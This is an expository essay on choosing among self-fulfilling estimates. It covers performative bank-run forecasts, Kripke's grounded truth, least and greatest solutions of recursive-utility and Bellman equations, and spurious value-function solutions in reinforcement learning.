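# Choosing among value estimates that make themselves true

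## How an estimate can make itself true, and why several can

Some estimates change the thing they estimate. The usual example is a forecast of a bank run. A bank lends out most of its deposits and keeps only a little in cash, so it can fail if many depositors withdraw at once, and a depositor who expects others to withdraw has a reason to withdraw first. When a newspaper publishes the probability of a run, readers act on it and the probability changes. Machine learning researchers call such a forecast performative; philosophers of social science have mostly called it reflexive. A private estimate can have the same effect, because an agent's estimate of how good an option is can change what the agent does with the option, and so how good the option turns out to be.

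When several different estimates would each prove correct if adopted, correctness alone cannot determine which to adopt, and some further rule is needed. Economists, logicians and computer scientists have each encountered this problem and described it in different terms. Here, a *valuation* is an agent's estimate of the worth or probability of a state, an option or an outcome. The *reaction map*, written f, takes an adopted or announced valuation to the value that actually results. A valuation v is *self-consistent*, or a *fixed point* of f, if f(v) = v, which means that it is correct once it has taken effect.

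Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, put numbers on the bank. Let p be the published probability of a run and f(p) the probability after readers have seen it:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The product on the right is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so f(p) = p at those three values. A newspaper that announces 0.1 is right, but it would also have been right if it had announced 0.9 to the same readers about the same bank. Other announcements miss. Announcing 0.5 leads to a probability of 0.476, and announcing 0.8 leads to 0.821. The cubic is an illustration and does not come from data on depositors, but its shape is reasonable for a panic that feeds on itself.

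Suppose the newspaper keeps revising, each time replacing its forecast with the probability that the last one produced. Near a fixed point, each revision multiplies a small error by the slope of f there. At 0.1 the derivative of the product is (0.1 − 0.6)(0.1 − 0.9) = 0.4, so the slope of f is 1 − 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. The same calculation gives 1.225 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.9.

| Fixed point | Slope of f | Next forecast after starting 0.01 too high | Where revision then leads |
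|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.104 | back to 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 1.225 | 0.612 | away, to 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.906 | back to 0.9 |

Starting from 0.5, the forecasts fall to 0.476, 0.446, 0.410 and so on, reaching about 0.116 after ten rounds. Starting from 0.7, they rise to about 0.88 after ten rounds. A forecast stays at 0.6 only if it starts at exactly 0.6.

More than one forecast can be correct only if the public responds strongly enough to forecasts. Between two fixed points, the result has to rise by exactly as much as the forecast does, so the slope of f must average 1 over the gap. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and a group of trackers can make more than one expectation about itself come true. Drivers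 who avoid a road because they expect a traffic jam on it are hermits. Their reaction map slopes downwards, and a continuous downward curve meets the line f(p) = p only once.

### The dispute over public forecasts

Early writers on forecasting worried more that no forecast could be correct than that several could. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because a public prediction can negate itself. If the forecaster adjusts the forecast to allow for the public's reaction, the public reacts to the adjusted forecast and falsifies it too, and so on without end. Perdomo (2025) traces the debate from Morgenstern onward in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*.

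Two papers from 1954 showed that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by the economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), modelled the market for a commodity whose suppliers pay attention to a published price forecast. In Palacio-Vera's account of their argument, the market price is a function R of the announced price P, and a correct public forecast is a P with R(P) = P. One exists if R is continuous and bounded. Herbert Simon made the same argument about election polls, where publishing the expected vote changes how people vote. Both papers use a theorem from topology.

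By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set in finitely many dimensions into itself has at least one fixed point. Examples of such sets are the interval from 0 to 1 and the set of all probability distributions over n outcomes.

In one dimension, the reason is that f(p) cannot be below p at p = 0 or above p at p = 1, and a continuous curve that starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

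Repeated adjustment need not reach the fixed point. The philosopher Roger Buck took the theorem to mean that a forecaster who keeps adjusting eventually catches up with the public, which Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called an "admittedly tempting mistake". Suppose that hermit drivers produce the map f(p) = 1 − p, where p is the announced probability of a jam. A forecaster who starts at 0.8 and keeps adjusting alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 forever, yet an announcement of 0.5 would be correct at once. Some reaction maps do produce Morgenstern's regress, but a correct forecast can exist even when this method of searching for it fails.

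If f is not continuous, a self-consistent forecast may not exist. If every driver avoids the road as soon as the forecast reaches 0.5 and takes it otherwise, f jumps from 1 to 0 there and no number is self-consistent. Simon's vote share also moves in jumps, because votes come in whole numbers. When voters react at different thresholds, each jump is about one vote wide and some forecast comes within a vote of the truth, but when many voters share a threshold, the gap between forecast and result can be large. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a general model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, kept to a cautious version of the original claim, that in most cases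 of self-defeating prediction at least one correct prediction exists in principle. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (2026) argues that some self-defeating reactions do make prediction impossible. These two claims are compatible, and much of the disagreement is over how common it is for no correct prediction to exist.

Proving that a correct forecast exists also doesn't show a forecaster how to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know every equation of the model to compute the correct forecast, including how far suppliers will believe the announcement, and each degree of belief gives a different correct forecast. Perdomo partly solves this problem by proving that a learning procedure can efficiently find forecasts that match the outcomes they cause. His proof needs no continuity assumption, but the forecaster must be allowed to randomise,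 and "match" means passing a chosen collection of statistical tests. For the road with the jump, a forecaster could announce 0.49 on half the days and 0.51 on the rest. Jams would follow every 0.49 and never a 0.51, so they would occur on half the days, in line with the average forecast. These forecasts would fail a test that checked each announcement separately, so the strength of the guarantee depends on which tests are chosen.

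### How many correct answers to expect

Brouwer's theorem does not determine how many fixed points there are. The next result gives a condition under which we never have to choose among them.

Suppose that f maps a complete metric space (a space with distances and no missing limit points) into itself, and that there is a constant L below 1 such that the distance from f(u) to f(v) is at most L times the distance from u to v, for all u and v. By Banach's theorem, f then has exactly one fixed point, and repeated updating converges to it from every starting point.

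The bank map fails the condition, since its slope at 0.6 is 1.225. The condition would hold if the readers' influence were weaker. For example, if the probability of a run were the average of f(p) and a fixed 0.3, the slope would never exceed 0.63, and there would be only one correct forecast, near 0.25, instead of three. The condition is sufficient for a single fixed point but not necessary, since the hermit map 1 − p shrinks no distances and still has only one.

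*The Knaster–Tarski theorem.* A complete lattice is an ordered set in which every collection of elements has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. If f maps a complete lattice into itself and is monotone, meaning that u ≤ v implies f(u) ≤ f(v), then f has a least and a greatest fixed point. The least fixed point is the greatest lower bound of all v with f(v) ≤ v.

This version does not need continuity. On the bank map, f(p) ≤ p holds from 0.1 to 0.6 and from 0.9 to 1, so the least fixed point is 0.1, the lowest of those values. Similarly, the greatest fixed point is 0.9, the highest value at which f(p) ≥ p. (Strictly, the cubic falls by about 0.0001 very close to zero, so the theorem applies on the interval from 0.01 to 1, which f maps into itself.) Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research observes in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*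 (2026) that monotonicity yields a canonical fixed point, whereas continuity, which Brouwer's theorem uses, guarantees only that one exists. But monotonicity yields two canonical fixed points, the least and the greatest, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. Forecasting the bank's survival instead of a run reverses the order, so the least and greatest swap.

### Rules for choosing among them

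A *selection rule* is any procedure that picks one self-consistent valuation, or one set of them, when there are several. Heitzig worries that whoever picks is making a decision about the asker's world, because someone who asks how likely an event is has given no grounds for preferring one self-fulfilling answer to another. The literature offers three main ideas about how to pick.

Optimality means adopting the valuation that does best once its own effect is counted. "Best" might refer to the outcome, in which case depositors would presumably want 0.1, or to accuracy. *Performative optimality* is the accuracy version, meaning the lowest loss, or the best score, on the data that the prediction itself brings about. A prediction can be optimal in this sense without being self-consistent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that even where a map has a single fixed point, some other forecast may earn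 a higher expected score. Perdomo gives an example of a forecast that matches its outcomes perfectly but has the largest expected error of any available forecast, because it brings about a state where outcomes are hard to predict.

Dynamic stability is a rule that prefers a fixed point to which repeated updating returns after a small disturbance. In one dimension, a slope strictly between −1 and 1 at that point is enough. The rule discards 0.6 and keeps 0.1 and 0.9, and the starting forecast decides between them. Oesterheld and colleagues count this in favour of updating, because the system reaches an honest forecast without choosing among honest forecasts to serve a goal. That seems right about the system's motives, but depositors may still lose their savings because the starting forecast was 0.61 rather than 0.59.

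"Stability" has another meaning in this literature. A prediction p is *performatively stable* if it scores best when the outcome distribution is held fixed at f(p), the distribution that p itself produces. Under a strictly proper scoring rule (a reward formula that makes honest reporting the only best policy when forecasts have no influence), the best forecast of a fixed distribution is that distribution, so p must equal f(p). For probability forecasts, performative stability is therefore the same as self-consistency and cannot be used to choose among fixed points. The forecast of 0.6, for example, is performatively stable even though it is dynamically unstable.

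### Groundedness

The remaining idea, *groundedness*, comes from logic. A value is grounded if it can be built up in stages from a starting point that assumes nothing about it. The philosopher Saul Kripke first defined the notion rigorously in *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975), while working on sentences that attribute truth to other sentences or to themselves.

Take a sentence, numbered (3), that reads "(3) is true". Suppose it is true; then things are as it describes, and no contradiction follows. Suppose it is false, and again no contradiction follows. Nothing outside the sentence settles the matter. This is the bank's predicament in miniature, with two self-consistent values and no fact to decide between them. (The liar sentence, "this sentence is false", is more like the road with the jump, since neither truth nor falsehood fits.)

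Kripke's remedy is to assign truth values in stages. At the start, "true" is undefined for every sentence. "Snow is white" gets its value from the color of snow. At the next stage, "true" applies to "snow is white", which makes "'Snow is white' is true" a true sentence. Kripke's example is "Some sentence printed in the *New York Daily News*, October 7, 1971, is true", which becomes true once any sentence in that day's paper is true. After all the finite stages, he combines the values assigned so far and continues.

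The construction works because it is monotone. A sentence that has received a value never loses it, so the stock of decided sentences can only grow, and the process comes to rest at a fixed point, where the word "true" applies to exactly the sentences that are true under that use of it. Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it gets a value somewhere along the way. Sentence (3) never does. Other fixed points make it true, and still others make it false, but the least one leaves it undecided. (Kripke's ordering is not a full lattice, because an interpretation that makes (3) true and one that makes it false have no common extension. Monotone maps on it have a least fixed point all the same.)

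Whether a statement is grounded usually depends on the facts, not on its wording. Jones's remark that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false is ordinary. But suppose Jones says nothing else about Watergate, and Nixon's assertions about it are half true and half false, apart from one more, that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. Then both remarks are paradoxical, even if neither man notices.

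Applying Kripke's idea to probabilities requires choosing where to start. Kripke could start at the bottom of his ordering, where no sentence has a value yet. The bottom of the ordinary ordering of numbers is zero, and a forecast of zero already assumes a great deal about the bank. Updating from zero does lead to 0.1, but the result relies on that assumption. A better analogue of Kripke's empty start is the *baseline*, the value that results when nobody gives an estimate. The formula for f does not contain the baseline, so it has to be found separately. The stages fall to 0.1 from a baseline of 0.3 and rise to 0.9 from a baseline of 0.7. A forecaster could also follow Kripke more literally by leaving the undecided part undecided and reporting a set of probabilities.

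Kripke offered his model for its formal richness and the intuitions it captures, and said he had not yet thought through a careful philosophical justification. His construction defines groundedness exactly, but it does not show that a grounded estimate is better to act on than an equally correct ungrounded one.

### True because adopted, or never tested

All three bank forecasts are self-fulfilling in a strict sense, meaning that each is true because somebody announced it. They are easy to confuse with *self-confirming* estimates, which can be false but survive indefinitely because the holder's own choices keep contrary evidence from appearing. Suppose a lender believes that 40 per cent of applicants from a certain district would default, when the real figure is 5 per cent. The lender turns them all away, sees no repayments, and so never has reason to revise the belief.

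The reaction map f distinguishes the two cases. If the lender's opinion has no effect on whether applicants could repay, f is flat at 0.05, and 0.05 is its only fixed point. The figure of 0.4 is then false, and a few experimental loans would reveal the error. A similar experiment would not show the newspaper's announcement of 0.9 to be wrong, because after that announcement an observer would find nine runs in ten. To discover that 0.1 would also have been correct, someone would have to change the announcement, not just collect more data under the old one.

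This also makes theories harder to test. Palacio-Vera notes that a false prediction may be confirmed when expectations are self-fulfilling, and a correct one may be falsified when they are self-defeating. "False" here has to mean that the prediction would not have come true if nobody had made it, because it does come true once it is made.

Real cases can mix the two. If enough lenders share the low opinion of the district, its businesses may fail because they can't get credit, and the default rate among them rises towards the estimate. The map is then no longer flat, and an estimate that began as an untested mistake can become true.

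## A utility defined in terms of itself: the lowest or the highest solution?

A forecast of a bank run changes the outcome because people read it and act on it. A valuation can also depend on itself without an audience, if a person judges a stream of consumption partly by how good the rest of it will seem tomorrow. Economists use such valuations to model saving and investment, and some of their models have more than one solution.

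Let C = (c1, c2, c3, …) be a stream that gives an amount of consumption for every period and never ends. Let SC = (c2, c3, …) be the same stream with its first period removed. The *Koopmans equation* is

U(C) = W(c1, U(SC))

U(C) is the utility of the whole stream. Economists call W the *aggregator* because it combines today's consumption, c1, with the utility of everything that follows, U(SC). A function U that satisfies U(C) = W(c1, U(SC)) for every stream C is a *recursive utility*. The reaction map f now takes a whole utility function U and returns the function whose value at C is W(c1, U(SC)), so a recursive utility is a fixed point of f.

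The most familiar aggregator is W(x, y) = u(x) + δy, where u(x) is the enjoyment from consuming x and δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly gives the discounted sum u(c1) + δu(c2) + δ²u(c3) + …

The economist Tjalling Koopmans derived the equation in 1960 from assumptions about preferences (Becker and Rincón-Zapatero, 2022, *Recursive Utility for Thompson Aggregators*). He assumed that a person's ranking of possible futures does not depend on what the person consumes today. He also assumed that the ranking stays the same as time passes, so that two streams with the same first period rank in the same order as their remainders. Because he started from preferences, he already had U and deduced W from it. Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey later reversed the procedure, taking W as given and solving for U. Most economists now work this way, because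 it is much easier to specify a plausible W than a plausible ranking of infinite streams. But several U's may solve the equation for the same W.

### When discounting leaves one solution

A *discounting condition*, named after the statistician David Blackwell, rules this out. It requires a constant β below 1 such that changing y changes W(x, y) by at most β times as much. Suppose two bounded utilities U and V both solve the equation. Their values for C differ by at most β times as much as their values for SC, which in turn differ by at most β times as much as their values once two periods are gone. After n steps, the difference for C is at most βⁿ times the largest gap between U and V anywhere. This bound shrinks to zero as n grows, so U and V are the same function. This is Banach's theorem applied to utility functions instead of numbers.

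Several widely used aggregators fail the condition. The best known describes Epstein–Zin preferences, which economists use to separate two attitudes that ordinary discounted utility ties together: dislike of risk and dislike of uneven consumption over time. In one common form,

U = (c^(1−σ) + δ I^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ)), with I = (E[U′^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ))

Here c is today's consumption, U′ is tomorrow's uncertain utility and E is the expected value. The number I is the sure utility the person would accept in place of U′. A higher σ means the person dislikes unevenness over time more, and a higher γ means the person dislikes risk more.

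To see the failure, take δ = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and γ = 1.5, and measure utility by its square root, s. The formula then reduces to s = √c + 0.9H, where H is the harmonic mean of tomorrow's possible values of s. If those values are 0.1 and 1 with equal probability, H is 0.182. Raising both by 0.1 lifts H to 0.338, so today's s rises by 0.141, which is more than 0.1. The harmonic mean gives most weight to the bad outcome, and the extra 0.1 doubles the bad outcome. (The condition fails in the original units too.)

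This failure doesn't prove that Epstein–Zin preferences have several solutions, but the risk remains. Bloise, Le Van and Vailakis (2024) note in *Do Not Blame Bellman* that economists have established uniqueness for these preferences only under restrictions.

### What never eating is worth

A simpler aggregator shows how a second solution arises. Becker and Rincón-Zapatero (2020), in *Thompson Aggregators, Scott Continuous Koopmans Operators, and Least Fixed Point Theory*, give the example

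W(x, y) = ½√x + ½√y

The slope of W in y is 1/(4√y). It exceeds 1 whenever y is below 1/16 and grows without limit as y approaches zero, so no β below 1 can bound it.

If consumption is zero in every period, removing the first period leaves the same stream, so its utility y must satisfy y = ½√y. This equation has two solutions, y = 0 and y = 1/4. If consumption is instead 1 in every period, the equation is y = ½ + ½√y, and its only solution is y = 1.

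Bloise and Vailakis (2018), in *Convex dynamic programming with (bounded) recursive utility*, found the same pattern in other cases. With the aggregator W(x, y) = √(x + βy), zero consumption has a utility of either 0 or β. The aggregator log(1 + x + βy)/θ, which Koopmans proposed with two colleagues, also gives zero consumption a second, positive utility whenever β is greater than θ. For concave aggregators of this type, a stream that always stays above some positive minimum has only one utility, so the dispute is about streams that run down to zero.

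The value of having nothing also affects the value of having very little. Suppose a person owns a crumb of size 0.0004, can eat it on any one day, and consumes nothing on every other day. The least solution gives zero consumption a value of 0, and the greatest gives it 0.25.

| When the person eats the crumb | Utility under the least solution | Utility under the greatest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.010 | 0.260 |
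| Tomorrow | 0.050 | 0.255 |
| In two days | 0.112 | 0.252 |
| In three days | 0.167 | 0.251 |
| Never | 0 | 0.250 |

Both columns satisfy the same Koopmans equation. Under the greatest solution, the person eats the crumb at once. Under the least solution, each extra day of delay raises utility towards 0.25, but never eating is worth 0, so there is no best plan.

In this example I find the greatest solution more sensible, even though it gives a positive number to a life without food.

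The ranking matters more than the number. Every other stream is worth more than 0.25 under that solution, so never eating is still the worst life available.

### How the solution adopted changes the plan

An agent who has to choose needs a second equation. Let v(x) be the highest utility the agent can get from a stock x. The *Bellman equation* sets v(x) equal to the best available combination of today's consumption and the value v of the remaining stock. A *stationary policy* is a rule that assigns one action to each level of the stock, regardless of the date.

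Bloise, Le Van and Vailakis give an example that amounts to eating a cake. The cake has size x, between 0 and 1, the agent eats an amount z today, and d is a number between 0 and 1:

v(x) = the maximum, over z from 0 to x, of min{x, dz + v(x − z)}

Each unit eaten adds d, and the total can never exceed the size of the cake. Bloise and colleagues point out that v(x) = dx and v(x) = x both solve the equation. So does v(x) = cx for every c from d to 1. With this v, the total dz + v(x − z) becomes cx − (c − d)z. If c equals d, the total doesn't depend on z, so any amount is optimal. If c is greater than d, every bite lowers the total, so the best choice is z = 0, which gives cx. Values of c below d fail because eating the whole cake at once would be worth dx, which is more than cx. Values above 1 fail because the total can't exceed x.

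With d = 0.5 and a whole cake, the value can be anything from 0.5 to 1. Suppose the agent adopts 0.8. Eating half today would give 0.25, plus 0.4 for the remaining half, for a total of 0.65. Keeping the whole cake is worth 0.8, so the agent keeps it. The agent faces the same comparison every day, so it never eats. An agent that adopted 0.5 would have no reason to wait.

The estimate of 0.8 depends only on itself. For an agent who never eats, the Koopmans equation becomes U(x) = min{x, U(x)}, and any U(x) from 0 to x satisfies it. A few loans would have corrected the lender's estimate, but the agent could not learn the value of never eating from any experiment, because W does not determine that value.

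Bloise and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution if every policy has exactly one utility. They take a policy g that is optimal under the greatest solution and apply it repeatedly, starting from the least solution. Since g cannot do better than the best action, the values never rise, and they converge to a utility of g that is no higher than the least solution. The greatest solution is also a utility of g, so if g has only one utility, the least and greatest solutions must be equal.

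Several utilities can still lead to a single value. Bloise and Vailakis prove that, with a concave aggregator and a convex set of options, the Bellman equation has a single solution whenever the agent can keep consumption above some positive minimum. An agent with that option can avoid any loss in value by shifting the plan slightly towards it, so the disputed utilities have no effect. A steady income provides such an option, but a cake does not, because no finite cake can supply a fixed amount forever. The choice between solutions therefore matters most for someone living off a stock that can run out.

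Ordinary discounting does not always prevent the problem either when payoffs have no upper limit. Bloise, Le Van and Vailakis (2024), in *An approximation approach to dynamic programming with unbounded returns*, consider an agent whose savings grow by a factor of 1/δ each period and who gets √(z + 1) − 1 from spending z. Let δ be 0.9 and wealth 10. The best plan is to spend 1 each period, which keeps wealth at 10 and gives a discounted sum of 4.14. But v(x) = γx also solves the Bellman equation for every γ of at least ½, so the equation also allows wealth of 10 to be worth 5 or 50. An agent who follows any of these solutions saves everything forever and gets a discounted sum of zero.

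Here the extra solutions are easy to dismiss because the agent's stated aim is the discounted sum, which anyone can calculate. Allowing only values that grow no faster than a multiple of √x also excludes them. But with a general aggregator, there is no separate sum to check the solutions against.

### The case for the least solution

Becker and Rincón-Zapatero call the least fixed point the equation's principal solution, and advise economists to choose it when a model has several solutions. They build it in stages, starting from the function that gives every consumption stream a utility of 0. The first stage is W(c1, 0), which counts one period of consumption and nothing after it. The second is W(c1, W(c2, 0)), and so on. With the square-root aggregator and a constant stream of 1, the first four stages are 0.5, 0.854, 0.962 and 0.990, and later stages continue to rise towards 1. If consumption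 is always zero, every stage is 0.

Their main argument is that this procedure needs the least information. Each stage uses consumption from only finitely many periods, whereas their construction of the greatest solution works down from a high function that depends on the largest amount (adjusted for growth) anywhere in the infinite stream. They borrow from theoretical computer science the idea of ordering approximations by how much information they contain. In that field, a higher stage of a computation contains everything in the stages below it.

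This resembles Kripke's construction of grounded truth, although zero, unlike "undefined", is already a definite value. The analogy works better if we read each stage as a lower bound. Every solution gives a stream at least its utility at each stage, so the least solution gives a stream only the utility already guaranteed by finite stretches of consumption. In the cake example, the stages starting from zero reach dx in one step and stay there, and never eating gets no credit, which seems right.

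The informational advantage is smaller than it looks. If consumption never exceeds 1, the greatest solution for the square-root aggregator is the limit of W(c1, W(c2, … W(cN, 1))) as N grows, and stage N also uses only the first N periods. For zero consumption, the stages are 0.5, 0.354, 0.297 and so on, falling towards 0.25. The only additional information needed is the cap on consumption, which can take work to find in a complicated model but does not require knowing the entire future.

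Becker and Rincón-Zapatero also offer an argument based on Scott's topology, a notion of nearness that the logician Dana Scott defined for computations that build up their answer. In this topology, the rising stages eventually enter every neighbourhood of the least solution and stay there. Scott continuity is enough to prove that the least solution exists, but not that the limit of the falling stages is a solution. The result is correct, but the topology is designed to treat rising and falling sequences differently. The argument therefore supports the least solution only for someone who already accepts that lower utilities contain less information.

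### The case for the greatest solution

Bloise and colleagues prefer the greatest solution because an agent can achieve it. They prove that the greatest value is *upper semicontinuous*, which means that if a sequence of stocks approaches x, the value at x is at least as high as any level that the values along the sequence approach. Together with their other assumptions, this guarantees that every stock has a best action, and that the stationary policy of always taking the best action for the current stock attains the greatest value under the greatest utility.

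The least value has no such guarantee. In general an agent can only approximate it, and may need plans that change over time. One example has a single state and three actions, A, B and C. Action B turns a future value v into √(v + 1) − 1, and action C turns it into v/3 − 1/5. Under the least utility, repeating A or B forever is worth −1 and repeating C forever is worth −0.3, so no stationary policy does better than −0.3. But taking B once and then C forever is worth −0.163. Taking B twice before switching to C is worth −0.085, and taking it three times is worth −0.044. These values approach 0, the least solution of the Bellman equation, but no plan reaches it.

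The crumb example has the same structure. The least solution of its Bellman equation values the crumb at 0.25, and the policy it implies is to wait every day. An agent who follows this policy never eats and gets 0 under the least utility. If there were a last day, the agent would wait until then and eat, which is why the least solution looks reasonable as a limit of plans with a finite horizon. Bloise and colleagues acknowledge the appeal of the least solution in a remark on Epstein–Zin preferences, where zero is a natural floor but a suitable ceiling has to be worked out for each model. They still advise considering only the greatest value, out of prudence, because the least may not have a usable policy.

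Another of their examples, a second cake problem, is less persuasive. The least value there is x, and the Bellman equation misleadingly counts never eating as optimal, although that policy yields 0 under the least utility. But eating the whole cake at once is also optimal under the equation, and it yields x. The equation's only failure here is that it doesn't distinguish the good policy from the bad one.

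Continuity is another reason to prefer the greatest solution in some cases. With the square-root aggregator, a constant stream of 0.0001 has only one possible utility, about 0.26, and as the constant shrinks to zero the utility approaches 0.25. When consumption is exactly zero, the greatest solution is 0.25, but the least solution drops to 0. Bloise and Vailakis prove that, for concave aggregators such as this one, the greatest solution is the only upper semicontinuous utility that never falls when consumption rises. Here it is also dynamically stable. With zero consumption, repeated updating takes an estimate of 0.01 to 0.05, then 0.112, and on towards 0.25. Only an estimate of exactly 0 stays at 0.

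None of this helps with the first cake, where the greatest solution is v(x) = x and the stationary policy that attains it is never to eat. Dynamic stability doesn't determine which solution to choose, because an agent who moves from 0.8x to 0.81x stays at 0.81x. If a policy attains a value, that is a reason to adopt the value only if the agent accepts the utility behind it. Bloise and colleagues recommend the greatest value on the condition that every utility consistent with the aggregator is a legitimate aim. Someone who thinks an uneaten cake is worth nothing rejects that condition and should choose dx.

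The two recommendations therefore conflict less than they appear to, and neither works in every case. The least solution gives the better answer for the cake, and the greatest for the crumb. Both judgements depend on how we value never eating compared with eating late, which W does not specify.

In their paper on unbounded payoffs, Bloise, Le Van and Vailakis choose the least solution when payoffs are positive and have no upper limit. They cap the payoffs and solve the capped problem, which has a single solution because of discounting. As they raise the cap, the values converge to the least solution of the original problem. When payoffs are negative and have no lower limit, the same method leads to the greatest solution. They call the inconsistency with their other paper "only apparent", because in this paper they treat as illegitimate any utility that solutions to capped problems cannot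 approach.

In both cases they select the utility reached by starting from zero and applying the Koopmans equation repeatedly. Zero is the lowest admissible value when payoffs are positive and the highest when they are negative. The method recovers the discounted sum whenever there is one. It can't be used for Epstein–Zin preferences, because capping the payoffs can still leave more than one solution.

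## A learning agent's estimates of its own options

A reinforcement learner is a program that chooses actions, receives rewards and adjusts its choices to collect more reward. Its *policy* is the rule that assigns an action to each state it can be in. Many such programs also keep a *value function* v, where v(s) is an estimate of the total reward still to come from state s. If the agent always acts as well as it can, the correct estimates normally satisfy a version of the Bellman equation:

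v(s) = the maximum, over actions a, of r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. *Value iteration* starts from any guess for v, computes the right-hand side, takes the result as the new guess and repeats.

As in the savings example, the agent aims for a total that an observer can add up, so some solutions to its equation are mistakes.

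### Waiting forever

Suppose an agent can either stop or wait. Stopping gives a reward of 1 and ends the problem, while waiting gives 0 and returns the agent to the same decision. Without discounting, the value v of being in this position satisfies v = max{1, v}, so every v of at least 1 is a solution. An agent that estimates v as 10 compares 1 for stopping with 0 + 10 for waiting, so it waits forever and receives nothing.

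The agent's own checks don't reveal the mistake. A typical learner compares its estimate with the reward it has just received plus its estimate for the next state. Here that sum is 0 + 10, which matches its estimate. A learner that waited to compare its estimate with the final total would never see that total.

The estimate of 10 solves the Bellman equation, but it is not self-consistent in the way the bank forecasts were. An agent with an estimate above 1 always waits and gets 0, while an agent with an estimate below 1 stops and gets 1. At exactly 1 the two actions tie, so the agent gets 1 if it stops and 0 if it always waits. Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, study the same example with costs instead of rewards, and note that a bad policy can pass the usual test for optimality even when the agent has the correct value.

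Any discounting removes the extra solutions. The equation becomes v = max{1, γv}. If waiting were the better action, v would equal γv and so would be 0, but stopping gives 1. The only solution is therefore v = 1. Value iteration also corrects a false estimate, though slowly if γ is close to 1. Starting from 10, it reaches 1 after 22 updates with γ = 0.9 and after 230 with γ = 0.99.

This is Banach's theorem again, and it requires bounded values. Bertsekas (2017), in *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, gives an example where it fails without them. In one version, an agent in state x moves to state 2x with probability ½, and otherwise the process ends, so it lasts two steps on average. Every reward is 0, so the true value is 0 everywhere. The Bellman equation is v(x) = ½v(2x), and when x is positive, v(x) = cx solves it for every c. An agent that values state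 1 at 1 has an even chance of reaching a state it values at 2, so its estimate equals the average of what it will estimate next, and the same holds at every later step.

### Policies that finish

Bertsekas and Yu call a policy *proper* if it is certain to reach the end of the problem eventually, whatever the starting state. Stopping is proper and waiting forever is improper. In *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (1991), Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis showed that if some policy is proper and every improper policy has infinite cost from at least one state, then, under some technical conditions on the actions, the Bellman equation has a single solution and value iteration reaches it from any initial estimates. If waiting has no cost, the condition on improper policies fails, because an agent can repeat a zero-cost cycle forever.

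The rewards determine whether the proper policy is also the best one. Suppose stopping gives a reward of −1 instead of 1, and waiting still gives 0. The equation is now v = max{−1, v}. The true optimum is 0, which the agent gets by never stopping, but the best proper policy is worth −1.

| | Stopping pays 1 | Stopping costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions of the Bellman equation | every v ≥ 1 | every v ≥ −1 |
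| True optimum | 1 | 0 |
| Best proper policy | 1 | −1 |
| Value iteration from −5 | 1 | −1 |
| Value iteration from 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Value iteration from 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Limit as a small discount vanishes | 1 | 0 |
| Limit as a small charge per step vanishes | 1 | −1 |

The last row describes the method that Bertsekas and Yu use in their proofs. They add a small charge δ to every step, which gives improper policies infinite cost and changes the cost of a proper policy only slightly. In the second problem the equation becomes v = max{−1 − δ, v − δ}. No number equals itself minus δ, so the only solution is −1 − δ, which approaches −1 as δ shrinks. Discounting gives v = max{−1, γv}, whose only solution is 0. Each method leaves a single solution, but the agent stops under the charge and never stops under discounting, even though both methods look like harmless technical adjustments.

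The right choice depends on what the problem is for. If the agent is a delivery robot and stopping means completing the delivery, the true optimum is never to deliver. Anyone who wanted the parcel to arrive would prefer the proper policy, or would admit that the costs left out the value of the delivery. For someone who cares only about the stated costs, −1 is the wrong choice.

For problems with finitely many states, Bertsekas and Yu prove that the value of the best proper policy solves the Bellman equation and that value iteration converges to it from any start at or below it. (They state the result in costs, so their inequality is reversed.) The proof assumes that some proper policy exists, that the true optimum is finite, and that a continuity condition holds. *Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2016) extends the idea to problems that have no natural end. Roughly,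 a policy is *regular* for a chosen set of starting guesses if repeatedly evaluating the policy leads from every guess in the set to the policy's actual value. Waiting fails this test because evaluating it returns whatever guess went in.

*Dynamic Programming without Contractivity* (2026) treats a unique value for every policy as a minimal precondition for a coherent problem. The equation v = max{1, v} is badly posed by that standard, because the policy of waiting gives v = v, which any value satisfies. But the total reward from waiting is 0, so the agent's aim is still clear.

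### Why starting from zero works

The classical results, from the 1960s, apply when all rewards have the same sign. David Blackwell studied *positive* dynamic programming, in which no reward is below zero, and Ralph Strauch studied *negative* dynamic programming, in which no reward is above zero. The true optimum is the least non-negative solution of the Bellman equation in the positive case and the greatest non-positive solution in the negative case. These rules give 1 and 0 for the two problems in the table.

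Value iteration from zero finds the true optimum in both cases, although the negative case requires a further condition, such as a finite number of actions in each state. After k rounds, the estimate is the best total the agent can get from k steps of reward plus the initial guess for the state it ends up in. With an initial guess of 0, the estimate includes only rewards the agent receives within k steps, whereas a guess of 10 may add 10 units of reward that never arrive.

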